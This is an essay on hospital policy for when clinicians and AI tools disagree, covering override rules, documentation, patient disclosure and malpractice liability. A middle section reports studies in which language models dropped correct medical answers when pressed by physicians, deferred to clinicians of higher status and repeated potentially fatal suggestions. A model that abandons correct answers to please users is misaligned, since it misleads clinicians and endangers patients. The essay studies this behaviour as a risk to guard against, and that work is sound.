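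Some tools prevent an action instead of starting one, such as an infusion pump that refuses a dose above a set limit. These safety blocks need the opposite rule, because overriding one lets a possibly dangerous action go ahead, the kind of mistake Pozzi and colleagues' rollercoaster example illustrates. A second person should confirm the override if there is time, and the hospital should provide an emergency release for when there isn't.

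### Model clause

A policy could adopt this wording:

> The treating clinician decides on the patient's care, with the patient's agreement, and no clinician has to follow the output of an AI tool. When a clinician's judgement differs from the output, the clinician may decide alone if a mistake would do little harm or staff could correct it in time. If a mistake could do serious harm, the clinician must recheck the patient's information and the output before deciding. A second clinician must also give an opinion if the harm would be hard to reverse, the patient can safely wait, and the treating clinician cannot name relevant evidence that the tool lacked. This applies both to rejecting the output and to giving up one's own judgement in favour of it. We may waive the second opinion for a tool with a poor record here. If the patient cannot safely wait, the treating clinician acts and seeks the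 second opinion afterwards. Agreement from an AI tool does not replace a second human check that we already require. An AI tool may act without a clinician's approval only on tasks we have listed as low-risk and reversible, and any clinician caring for the patient may stop it at once without giving a reason. Overriding a safety block requires a second person, except in an emergency. For each tool, we will publish examples of decisions that a clinician may make alone, decisions that require a recheck, and decisions that require a second opinion, and revise them as we learn how often the tool and our clinicians are right.

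## The steps to take and record in an individual case

Under the graded scheme, a clinician who disagrees with an AI tool knows whether to decide alone, recheck or call a colleague. The order of the remaining steps also matters, because a colleague's advice may come too late if the patient has already gone home.

Take an invented case. An emergency doctor examines a man who fell on his hand, reads his wrist X-ray as normal and plans to send him home with painkillers. Software then marks a possible fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone near the thumb. These fractures often don't show on the first X-ray, and an untreated one can heal badly and leave the wrist stiff. The doctor could work through the disagreement like this:

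1. Record the first judgement, where the task allows. "No fracture, home" is enough. If the doctor writes it after glancing at the software's mark, it is no longer independent. Some tasks don't allow this step, since a sepsis alert may be the reason a nurse went to the bedside at all.
2. Check that the tool had the right patient, current data and a use it was validated for. Here that means the correct wrist, today's images and software tested on adults. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, give the example of a fluent AI summary that omits a recent change of medication. Clinicians may skip this check when they like the answer, so they should do it before accepting an output as well as before rejecting one.
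3. Name the source of the disagreement, whether evidence, weighing, values or plain error. A gap in evidence calls for more examination, while a difference in values calls for a talk with the patient. Heatmaps, which colour the part of an image that most affected the output, help less than they seem to. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* warns that they show where the software found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. If the source is unclear, the doctor should write "unclear" and not assume a software error.
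4. Look for the evidence that would settle it. The doctor asks what would change their mind, then presses the hollow at the base of the thumb, where tenderness suggests a scaphoid fracture. It hurts. An MRI scan could settle the matter, but repeating the same X-ray an hour later probably wouldn't.
5. Take a safe interim action. A splint protects the bone if it is broken and does little harm if it isn't. Interim plans tend to fail when they have no end date, so the doctor books the scan before the patient leaves.
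6. Consult if the case's grade requires it. The splint and scan keep this decision reversible, so a recheck is enough. How sure the doctor feels is a poor guide. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that veterinary radiologists who had committed to a provisional finding were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when the AI disagreed with them.
7. Decide. One named person chooses the plan. Otherwise, on a busy shift, the patient may get whatever the software or the previous doctor left in place.
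8. Tell the patient where it matters. This man needs to know why he is wearing a splint for a fracture that the doctor can't see, or he may take it off.
9. Record the disagreement and the plan before the shift ends, while the reason is still fresh.

### When there are only minutes

A clinician can't work through all nine steps when a decision is urgent. They should check that the output belongs to this patient, take the action that would do least harm if it proved wrong, and have someone call for help in the meantime. Suppose software finds no blocked artery on the brain scan of a woman whose speech and right arm failed an hour ago. The doctor should still call the stroke team, because a needless call takes a few minutes of the team's time, while a missed stroke could leave her permanently unable to speak.

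Some urgent choices are dangerous either way, such as whether to give a blood thinner to a patient who may be bleeding. The clinician then has to act on their own judgement, which at least includes what they can see at the bedside. Hospitals can make this easier by agreeing in advance on a default action for each AI tool used in urgent decisions.

Pan and colleagues suggest a rapid confirmation in which each team member has an explicit role, followed by a documented review if the action couldn't wait. They also warn that staff may overuse emergency exceptions. A clinician with no time to write can say their first judgement aloud for a colleague to note. The later entry should give both the time of the decision and the time of writing, because reasons written after the outcome is known tend to fit it.

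### Whether the clinician or the AI should go first

Radiologists distinguish second-reader software, which they consult after reading the images themselves, from concurrent software, which shows its results as they read. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* also describes first-reader software, with which the radiologist reviews only the candidates the AI picks out.

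Recording provisional findings before seeing the AI's protects clinicians from some of its errors. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their minds after seeing its findings. They took no longer than the others. But they found the AI less useful, and since it outperformed the radiologists in this test, some of the advice they rejected was good.

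In a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 US doctors worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. They scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% without AI. The trial was too small to show whether the three-point gap was real. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Doctors who went first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds against 631), or a minute and a half longer after the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

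However, doctors who went first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to do its own analysis, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The doctors who went first may therefore have received a poorer second opinion, and the trial can't separate the effect of that from the effect of forming a view first.

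Other evidence is mixed. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports large gains in accuracy whether doctors saw the AI's suggestions after their own diagnosis or during it. According to an essay in Time, a Duke University team tested software that finds swelling and small bleeds on brain scans and concluded that radiologists should read carefully first because the tool raised false alarms. False reassurance is also a danger. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test in which AI missed the finding on 14 of 60 mammograms. In those cases, radiologists working without AI had 32% higher sensitivity than radiologists using it.

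The time required probably depends more on the tool than on the order of the steps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, which studied the same kind of task, AI added about 15 seconds for both a junior and a senior radiologist.

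The better argument for human-first working is that it leaves an independent first judgement on record, since these results don't show that it is more accurate overall. It may also help in court. In a study reported by AJMC (2026), mock jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan without AI and then again with it. Spending a minute on this is reasonable for a decision that could seriously harm someone, but not for every drug warning. With a language model, clinicians can get most of the benefit of both orders by writing down their own view without showing it to the model, and giving the model only the facts.

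### Why to save a language model's first answer

A language model may change its answer when a doctor objects, which an AI scan reader does not do. The doctor can then mistake the new answer for independent support.

In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (August 2026), Zhu, Pan and colleagues tested how readily this happens. They gave 308 exam-style questions, each with a case and five possible answers, to GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5. They then used scripted messages to press the models in different ways, without changing the facts of the case. In one experiment, the message told models that had answered correctly that someone disagreed, but gave no reason or alternative answer. The table shows how often the models then abandoned the correct answer.

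| Who disagreed | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Three physicians | 9.7% | 28.5% | 39.8% |
| Hospital review committee | 29.6% | 13.2% | 21.5% |
| Three physicians, with a statement that the guideline supports the model | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

One doctor who disagrees without giving a reason is unlikely to change a model's correct answer, but a doctor who gives an argument is much more likely to. GPT-4o gave up 31% of its correct answers when a message made a plausible but false argument for a wrong answer, compared with 1% when the message only named the wrong answer. It corrected 93% of its errors when given a valid argument, compared with 20% when given only the correct answer. A conscientious doctor who explains their thinking therefore applies the strongest pressure in the study, and this can change the model's answer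 whether or not the doctor is right.

The models also deferred more to clinicians of higher status. In a separate test that supplied the clinician's opinion along with the case, GPT-4o switched to the clinician's answer in 2% of disagreements with a medical student and 13% with a specialist. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 4% and 14%, and Qwen3.7-plus in 3% and 6%. When told that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases, the models abandoned 5% to 12% of their correct answers and fixed 33% to 70% of their wrong ones. GPT-4o was also less receptive to a doctor from a rural community hospital than to one from a prestigious academic centre. Persistence had some effect too, with GPT-4o changing a correct answer at some point in 23% of cases when the researchers repeated a bare disagreement for ten turns.

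Real consultations rarely offer five options with one known to be correct, so the rates in practice could be quite different. Newer models aren't necessarily firmer. Claude Sonnet 5 gave way to three physicians more often than the other models did.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when it tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 harder cases. When given a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis less often, with an average drop of 5 percentage points and a drop of 30 for GPT-4o. The models also repeated harmful suggestions. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the proposed next steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal.

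How much a clinician can infer from a model changing its answer depends on the model. When Lopez and colleagues argued with GPT-4o, it switched to the correct diagnosis every time it had been wrong, but it also switched to a plausible wrong one in 97% of the cases where it had been right, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. Versions of GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched in about 27% of cases when the clinician was right and 6% or 7% when the clinician was wrong. Their agreement was some evidence that the clinician was right, but they kept their wrong answer in most of the cases where the clinician correctly challenged it.

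A clinician should start a new conversation for each patient, enter the findings without a diagnosis, and save the first answer together with the prompt. Arguing with the AI after that can be useful. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI described a patient as feverish, and one doctor pointed out that the patient's temperature was below the threshold for fever. The AI corrected itself, and the doctor could verify the correction against the case notes. If the AI changes its answer without citing anything the clinician can check, the clinician should treat the first answer as the AI's opinion. Clinicians who want to share their own view early should say how unsure they are. In three newer models, adding "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading input.

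### What to write down

The record needs five entries. This is how the doctor might complete them for the wrist injury:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| AI output and version | Possible scaphoid fracture, left wrist, score 71 out of 100; fracture software version 3.2, 14:10 |
| Clinician's finding | No fracture, home with painkillers (recorded 14:05, before seeing output) |
| Reason in one line | Tender over scaphoid on re-examination; early fracture may not show on X-ray |
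| Action | Splint fitted; patient told why |
| Follow-up | MRI booked for 12 March; fracture clinic to act on the result and add it here |

The record should include the tool's version, because an update can change how the tool behaves. For a language model, it should also include the prompt and the first answer, since Everett and colleagues found that the model could give different doctors different suggestions for the same case. Staff should read the score carefully, because 71 out of 100 does not mean a 71% chance of a fracture. Staff most easily forget the follow-up, but it is the only entry that can later show whether the clinician or the tool was right. The hospital needs that information for the record to be useful when it pools its cases.

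Software can fill in the output, version and times, so the clinician only has to write one line. Even so, recording every disagreement would be a mistake. A doctor who dismisses 30 drug warnings in a shift and spends 20 seconds explaining each would lose ten minutes, and would probably soon start typing "not relevant". But alerts in the German screening programme are so rare that writing a line for each would take very little time.

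A sensible rule is to require a note whenever the grade calls for a recheck or a second opinion, and to leave routine low-harm alerts to the automatic log. Clinicians should also be able to add a note about a minor alert that seems dangerous or keeps recurring.

Clinicians should note when they follow the AI against their first judgement, just as they do when they override it. AuntMinnieEurope advises radiologists to write one line "every time you overrule the model or it overrules you", so that after a year they know where the tool fails in their own department. A log of overrides alone would omit the AI errors that clinicians accept. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice overturned a correct independent assessment in 7% of consultations. When doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial revised their answers after seeing the AI's, their final diagnosis and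 next steps improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12. A record of only the final answer would not show either kind of change.

However, a 2023 pilot study, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found that wrong AI results misled radiologists more when they believed the results would stay in the patient's file than when they believed the results would be deleted. Some radiologists may have worried about how rejecting a result would look later. Deleting the AI's output would leave nothing to learn from, so it is better to keep it, with the clinician's first judgement and reason beside it.

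### Who verifies and signs off a high-risk recommendation

Pan and colleagues describe a cancer service where an AI tool drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient with failing kidneys and changing blood results. The dose looks plausible, but it may not reflect the hospital's protocol, recent dose changes or the trend in the results. The case needs someone to check these things and someone with the authority to order the drug.

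Their framework sorts tasks by how much of the work a hospital may delegate to AI:

- Drafting notes and summarising records are assistive tasks, which a clinician checks before using the result.
- Flagging a drug interaction or a dose that may be too high for the patient's kidneys needs a clinician's review, with a pharmacist's help where relevant.
- Routine steps such as scheduling follow-up may go ahead under preset rules and later audit.
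- Final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing and treatment selection stay with a physician, and the AI may supply only information or options.

For the chemotherapy dose, the physician holds a focused review with colleagues such as a pharmacist, nurse or specialist, then makes the decision and signs an explicit statement of it. High-stakes or contested cases also get a second review. Nobody has yet tested this proposed framework in practice, and Pan and colleagues accept that too many checks could delay care and tire staff.

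For a disputed drug dose, a hospital would need to specify who checks what. It could have the pharmacist recalculate the dose from the latest kidney results, the nurse confirm the patient's weight and current condition, and the oncologist sign. Each should record what they checked, because "reviewed and agreed" could mean anything from a full recalculation to a glance. Different people should verify and sign, and the AI tool cannot do either. If the pharmacist still thinks the dose is unsafe, they should be able to hold the drug until a second oncologist has looked at the case.

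Second reviews take up senior staff's time, though a tool may save enough time elsewhere to make up for it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that replacing one of two human readers with AI would increase reviews to settle disputed or suspicious readings by 60%, but still cut total reading time by 32%.

### What to tell the patient

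*Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) reported that hospital leaders were still debating in September whether patients should know about AI in their care at all. The 34 German patients who joined focus groups for *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (Karger, 2026) wanted to know when a radiologist had used AI. They also wanted the physician to make an independent diagnosis instead of just checking that the AI's looked plausible. If the physician doubted the AI's diagnosis, only a minority would trust the physician without reservation. Most would want a third opinion, nearly always one involving another physician. The participants were well educated and comfortable with technology, so other patients may want something different.

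Telling patients about a disagreement can lower their trust in the clinician, depending on whether the clinician or the AI advised more testing. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine results from a lung cancer scan. When the radiologist advised less testing than the AI, 48% chose to follow the radiologist, compared with 63% when the two agreed. Radiologists who advised more testing than the AI lost no support. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to order an unnecessary scan or withhold the AI's result. Neither is acceptable, particularly as patients may later read the AI's result in their online records.

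Clinicians should tell the patient about a disagreement when it affects the patient's choices, when it depends on values, or when the plan involves less testing or treatment than the tool recommended. They don't need to mention every dismissed alert. Pan and colleagues suggest telling the patient that AI supported the analysis, that the physician reviewed it, that some uncertainty remains, and that the patient may ask questions or, where the law and ethics allow, decline the AI's involvement. Their sample wording covers the tool's help and the physician's review of its output, so a patient who heard it wouldn't know that the two had disagreed. The emergency doctor could say more directly, "The software marked a possible break. I can't see one, but you're sore in the place where it would be, so we'll protect your wrist until the scan."

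### When the other opinion comes from the patient's chatbot

Patients increasingly arrive with advice from a chatbot, which may have used data from a watch or home blood pressure monitor. The hospital didn't choose the chatbot and usually can't find out how it works. The patient's wording may also have influenced the answer, much as a doctor's wording can.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient-generated AI*, from February 2026, describes how US health systems coach staff to respond when patients bring in AI output. Several treat it as a starting point for conversation, much like the web pages that patients used to print out. Virginia Hospital Center gives clinicians a short standard message saying that AI can help patients prepare questions but does not provide a diagnosis. This message doesn't help a doctor whose patient has brought a correct answer.

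Xie, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, offer a more detailed procedure, also untested. The patient supplies a screenshot or the text, the name of the chatbot, the date, the period that any data cover and the reason for raising it. Staff then sort the advice by risk:

- General lifestyle advice needs only an ordinary conversation and no structured note.
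- Advice about medication, diagnosis or managing a disease goes to a clinician, who records what the chatbot recommended, why they accepted, changed or rejected it, any patient preference that affected the decision, and the agreed plan.
- Signs of immediate danger, such as suicidal thoughts, heart symptoms or a severe drug interaction, go straight to the hospital's emergency procedures.

Xie and colleagues would treat the advice as information reported by the patient if nobody can establish what it was based on. In their example, a chatbot tells a patient with chronic kidney disease to take frequent anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys further. The clinician should check the patient's kidney function and medicines, explain the risk, suggest something safer and record the decision.

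A chatbot's disagreement shouldn't trigger a second opinion by itself, because the hospital doesn't know how often that chatbot is right. But the disagreement may point to a fact that should, such as two weeks of high blood pressure readings that the doctor hadn't seen. Xie and colleagues also warn that patients with detailed AI summaries may get more of the clinician's attention than those without, so staff should prioritize patients by how ill they are rather than by how much documentation they bring.

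### Model clause

A policy could adopt this wording:

> For decisions where a mistake could do serious harm, the clinician records a first judgement before looking at an AI tool's output, unless the tool's alert prompted the assessment or the patient cannot wait. If the judgement and the output differ, the clinician checks that the tool had the right patient, current data and an approved use, looks for evidence that could settle the difference, and keeps the patient safe in the meantime. In an emergency, the clinician acts first and completes the record before the end of the shift. The record gives the AI output and version, the clinician's first finding, the reason for the decision in one line, the action and the follow-up. Clinicians make this record whether they override the output or follow it against their first judgement. Routine low-harm alerts need no note. Staff who consult a language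 model start by giving it the facts without their own opinion, and save its first answer before discussing the case further. For treatments on our high-risk list, one authorised clinician signs the order after a second qualified person has verified it, and an AI tool may not fill either role. The clinician tells the patient about a disagreement if it affects the patient's choices, if resolving it depends on the patient's values, or if it leads to less testing or treatment than the tool recommended. Clinicians treat advice from a patient's own AI tool as information from the patient, check any part that could affect a serious decision, and record how they responded to that part.

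## Who is liable when a clinician overrides or follows the AI

If a disagreement ends in harm, the patient may sue. Most claims over medical mistakes are for negligence, so the patient must prove that the clinician fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. A wrong decision is not negligent in itself, so a doctor who overrides a correct alert for a good reason may not be liable. A doctor may be liable, however, for following a wrong alert without thinking.

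*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains how English courts apply the standard of care. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper. The 1997 case *Bolitho* clarified that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can find even a common practice negligent. A doctor who followed clinical guidelines has strong evidence of reasonable care, and one who departed from them needs to explain why. US courts also rely on expert evidence about what competent clinicians do, though the rules vary by state.

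### Four situations and the standard of care

In *Potential Legal Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, a short JAMA analysis, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) sorted cases by whether the AI was right and whether the physician followed it. A patient usually has nothing to sue over when the physician follows a correct output or overrides a wrong one. Claims come from following a wrong output or overriding a correct one.

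They also separated AI advice to give standard care from advice to do something unusual. The table shows the combinations in which the patient is harmed.

| What the AI recommended | What the physician did | Is the physician likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, which was right for this patient | Overrode it | Yes |
| Standard care, which was wrong for this patient | Followed it | No |
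| Unusual care, which was right for this patient | Overrode it and gave standard care | No |
| Unusual care, which was wrong for this patient | Followed it | Yes |

In this analysis, a physician's liability depends on whether they gave standard care, regardless of the AI's advice. Suppose the standard dose of a drug is 100 mg and a tool recommends 300 mg. A doctor who gives 100 mg would probably not be held liable, even if experts later agree that 300 mg would have saved the patient. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of the value of a tool that improves on usual care. Price, Gerke and Cohen thought this could change if using AI became part of standard care.

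The scheme works better for treatment than for diagnosis, because no standard of care can specify whether a particular shadow is a tumour. The court has to decide whether a competent radiologist would have reported it. An AI flag is useful evidence for the patient because it suggests the tumour was detectable on that scan.

### What mock jurors decide

Jurors may give the AI's output more weight than this analysis does. In a study published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues presented mock jurors with malpractice cases about radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a CT scan. One radiologist missed bleeding in the brain, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Another missed lung cancer, and the patient died. Bettelheim reports that when AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7%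 did in the lung cancer case. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI, like the radiologist, had found nothing.

That comparison is more informative than the percentages, since many jurors would favour a brain-damaged patient whether or not a hospital used software. The radiologist missed the same abnormality whether the AI flagged it or not. Jurors may be reasonable to treat the two cases differently, because a radiologist who dismisses an alert has had a warning that the other radiologist never got. But this also means that an AI tool's miss can help a radiologist in court, even though the patient is just as badly off.

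Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. This makes sense because a trial focuses on the one alert that was right and leaves out the alerts the radiologist correctly dismissed. In the German screening programme, up to 91% of the alerts that contradicted a normal reading may have been false alarms. A juror who didn't know that could easily think that dismissing one was reckless.

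In a 2026 follow-up, Bernstein's group also found that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk and make jurors more likely to think the doctors had met their duty of care. Rechecking may therefore protect the doctor as well as the patient, provided the doctor has time to do it.

An earlier experiment suggests that AI advice can also help a doctor's defence. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge physicians who had accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice. Participants judged physicians who accepted advice to give standard care more favourably than those who rejected it. Physicians who rejected advice to give unusual care, and gave standard care instead, got no similar benefit. Participants therefore seem to have been more tolerant of doctors who follow AI advice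 to give unusual care than Price, Gerke and Cohen's analysis would predict.

People may also blame doctors for problems the doctors didn't cause. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University noted in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argued that responsibility "unduly shifts" to the human operator because people think that person controls how the technology is used.

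Mock juries are a poor guide to how often doctors will lose in court. In a real trial, each side calls experts, a judge explains the law, and jurors deliberate before deciding. Many claims settle or fail before any jury hears them, and in England a judge normally decides negligence claims alone. In both of Bernstein's cases, the radiologist missed something, whether or not the AI had flagged it, and the patient suffered catastrophic harm. These cases don't show how jurors would treat a surgeon who operated unnecessarily because a tool was wrong.

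The findings could still change how doctors behave. Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, in which clinicians order extra scans and examinations to avoid blame. The hypothetical screening tool from the first section flagged 54 women with breast cancer and 994 without it. A doctor who ordered more tests after every alert would put those 994 women through them unnecessarily, and would probably have found many of the 54 cancers anyway. The women without cancer would have no obvious way to complain, since each would have received more care than she needed.

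### What has happened in court

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that experts see few established precedents on how AI might change malpractice liability in a field like radiology. The article describes a wrongful death claim over a screening tool for heart abnormalities that reached Alabama's Supreme Court in 2023. The software's developer wasn't held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

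A policy rule such as "the clinician always decides" protects clinical judgement, but a vendor can also cite it in its own defence when a patient sues. The policy can keep the rule and add that it doesn't release the developer from responsibility for a faulty tool.

The law may be moving in the other direction for AI in general. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country were concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI systems are responsible for what those systems do. "You can't just hold the end user responsible," he said. But he was speaking broadly, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a court would apply this to a tool whose licence leaves the decision to a doctor.

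Brian Anderson, head of CHAI, said at a conference that healthcare providers are currently the liable party in most US states if something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He also described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and answer for what they do.

### When overriding a better tool could be negligent

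As tools become more accurate, patients' lawyers will be able to argue that a doctor should have followed one. Berz considers this argument under English law and concludes that accuracy alone doesn't create a duty to follow an AI tool. Overriding it could be negligent only if several conditions hold:

- The tool has regulatory approval, and the patient is one it was designed for.
- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it. Over time, general acceptance among doctors could take the place of a formal endorsement.
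- Its users had enough information beforehand about its purpose, training data and limits.
- The clinician can understand, in clinical terms, why it produced this particular output.

Even then, a doctor who overrides the tool isn't automatically negligent but has to give a reason. Under Berz's approach, a doctor could point to something about the patient, or to evidence that the developer trained the tool on a very different population. Unease about the tool or a few bad experiences with it would not be enough. This is similar to the graded scheme's requirement to cite a specific fact before dismissing a serious alert.

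Berz gives several reasons for not relying on accuracy alone. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor being sued. Good average results can hide poor results for ethnic minorities or people with rare diseases. Courts are also reluctant to decide what happened to one person from population statistics, such as a tool's accuracy score. The patient would have to show that the tool's superiority was decisive for this doctor and this patient, which Berz thinks will rarely be possible.

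A doctor who follows a wrong output would often have a good defence. In Berz's example, a tool for the early detection of neurological tumours fails to flag a brain tumour, and the doctor doesn't investigate further. If NICE had recommended the tool, relying on it would normally be reasonable. The defence weakens if:

- the doctor used the tool outside its intended scope, or on a group of patients for whom nobody had validated it;
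- the instructions or professional guidance said to verify results like this one;
- the patient's history, symptoms or other tests pointed the other way;
- the consequences of a mistake were grave and the tool gave no discernible reason for its answer.

In the last of these cases, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further. If an examination, scan or blood test then independently supports the output, relying on it is normally reasonable even if nobody can explain how the tool reached it.

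Missing records could decide some of these claims. Berz cites *Keefe*, in which an employer had failed to carry out the noise assessments the law required. The court viewed the employer's case sceptically and gave the worker's evidence more weight. But in *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court refused to draw a similar inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. If a hospital deletes an AI tool's output that it had a duty to keep, a judge could therefore interpret the gap in the patient's favour. The patient would still have to prove the claim, and the tool's mistake alone wouldn't be enough, since even a well-validated tool will sometimes be wrong.

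### Objections to Berz's conditions

Comparing the tool with the individual doctor fits poorly with the law that Berz describes, because English courts ask what an ordinarily competent doctor would have done and don't lower the standard for a less able one. If a tool is clearly better than ordinarily competent doctors, it seems odd to excuse a doctor because nobody has compared the tool with them personally. A highly skilled specialist has a better argument, but would need some evidence of being more accurate than the tool.

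The requirement that clinicians understand each output is also debatable. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. Berz accepts that doctors can rely on drug trials without knowing the details, but thinks that approval standards for AI give much weaker assurance. That is a good reason to demand better trials of AI tools, but a weaker one to demand explanations, which did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions in Jabbour's experiment. Berz also concedes that explanations and confidence scores may overwhelm clinicians.

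This requirement could also deny a claim to patients harmed because a doctor ignored an accurate but opaque tool, since doctors would have no duty to follow a tool they can't interpret. For some tools, particularly image readers, it would be better to base that duty on strong evidence from the hospital's own cases in which doctors and the tool disagreed.

The concern that AI may perform worse for minorities applies to doctors as well. A tool may perform worse for women than for men and still perform better for women than the cardiologists who use it. The relevant comparison is between the tool and the clinicians within each group.

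Berz's analysis also covers only tools that find patterns in medical data, not generative AI, so it doesn't settle whether a doctor could be negligent for ignoring a chatbot. Doctors can ask a chatbot almost anything, so NICE would struggle to endorse a general language model for "defined circumstances" as it can a tool that reads prostate scans.

### How Berz would settle conflicts

Berz considers resolving a conflict by letting an algorithm decide, asking a second physician, or having the doctor and patient settle it together. Berz doubts, however, that patients can judge between two experts when they are not equipped to assess either.

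Berz suggests that hospitals choose how to handle disagreements according to the clinical context. In high-stakes fields such as cancer or emergency care, a case could automatically go to human review if the tool reports low confidence or high risk. Hospitals could also combine further algorithmic analysis with a second medical opinion. For harder disputes, they could adapt the peer review and ethics consultation they already use when professionals disagree about a patient's best interests, or set up standing panels of doctors, data scientists, lawyers and ethicists.

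These suggestions are reasonable, but two need adjusting. A standing panel can review a pattern of cases or a slow treatment decision, but it can't help an emergency doctor at 3 a.m. And when doctor and tool disagree, the tool's low confidence is a strange trigger for a second opinion, because it gives the doctor more reason to trust their own view. A second opinion is more useful when a tool with a good local record gives a high-confidence answer and the doctor still wants to reject it.

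### What the AMA wants

*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA's liability framework, published on 29 October 2026, gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI tools distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control. As Tanner describes the framework's general principle, accountability should fall on the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce the harm.

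That principle is harder to apply when more than one party could have prevented the mistake. Suppose a developer tested its fracture software only on adults and mentioned this on page 40 of the manual. A hospital then switched it on for children, and a doctor relied on it and sent home a child with a broken wrist. The developer could have made the warning clearer, the hospital could have restricted the software to adults, and the doctor could have caught the error. A court would have to divide responsibility among them, and the child's family would have to sue several parties to be sure of including the right one.

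*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendor indemnification clauses. In an indemnification clause, one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses. The clause can protect a hospital by making the vendor pay for harm that its software causes, but it can also protect the vendor by making the hospital cover claims over a fault that only the vendor could have found or fixed. A doctor usually has no part in negotiating the contract and may never see it.

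In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws that protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Claims would then go to manufacturers and vendors, and possibly to health systems, instead of becoming malpractice claims against the physician. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors that result. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance.

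Holding a physician liable for an AI's mistake seems most unfair when the physician had no real chance to catch it. Triage software may misjudge how ill a patient is before the physician knows anything about the case. A tool may also recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the physician can't verify.

But the proposal, as Bettelheim describes it, applies better to doctors who follow an AI than to those who override it. A radiologist who dismisses a correct alert can hardly say that the AI product injured the patient, so the law would do little for them and might leave them worse off. If doctors are protected from liability when they follow an AI but not when they override it, many will follow it even when they think it's wrong.

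The AMA also represents the physicians who would benefit. In its earlier principles, it promised to keep pressing for limits on physicians' liability for AI, and in a brief on state policy it listed liability for using or not using AI among its priorities. Its arguments may still be right, but legislators should also hear from patients before taking away a legal claim patients now have.

### Views of hospitals, developers and patients' lawyers

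Hospitals agree with the AMA more about vendors' responsibilities than about their own. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because many systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to identify. The AMA's proposal on mandatory tools would make hospitals partly liable, which helps explain why control is so contentious. Anderson says health systems are deeply concerned about using agents for high-risk tasks.

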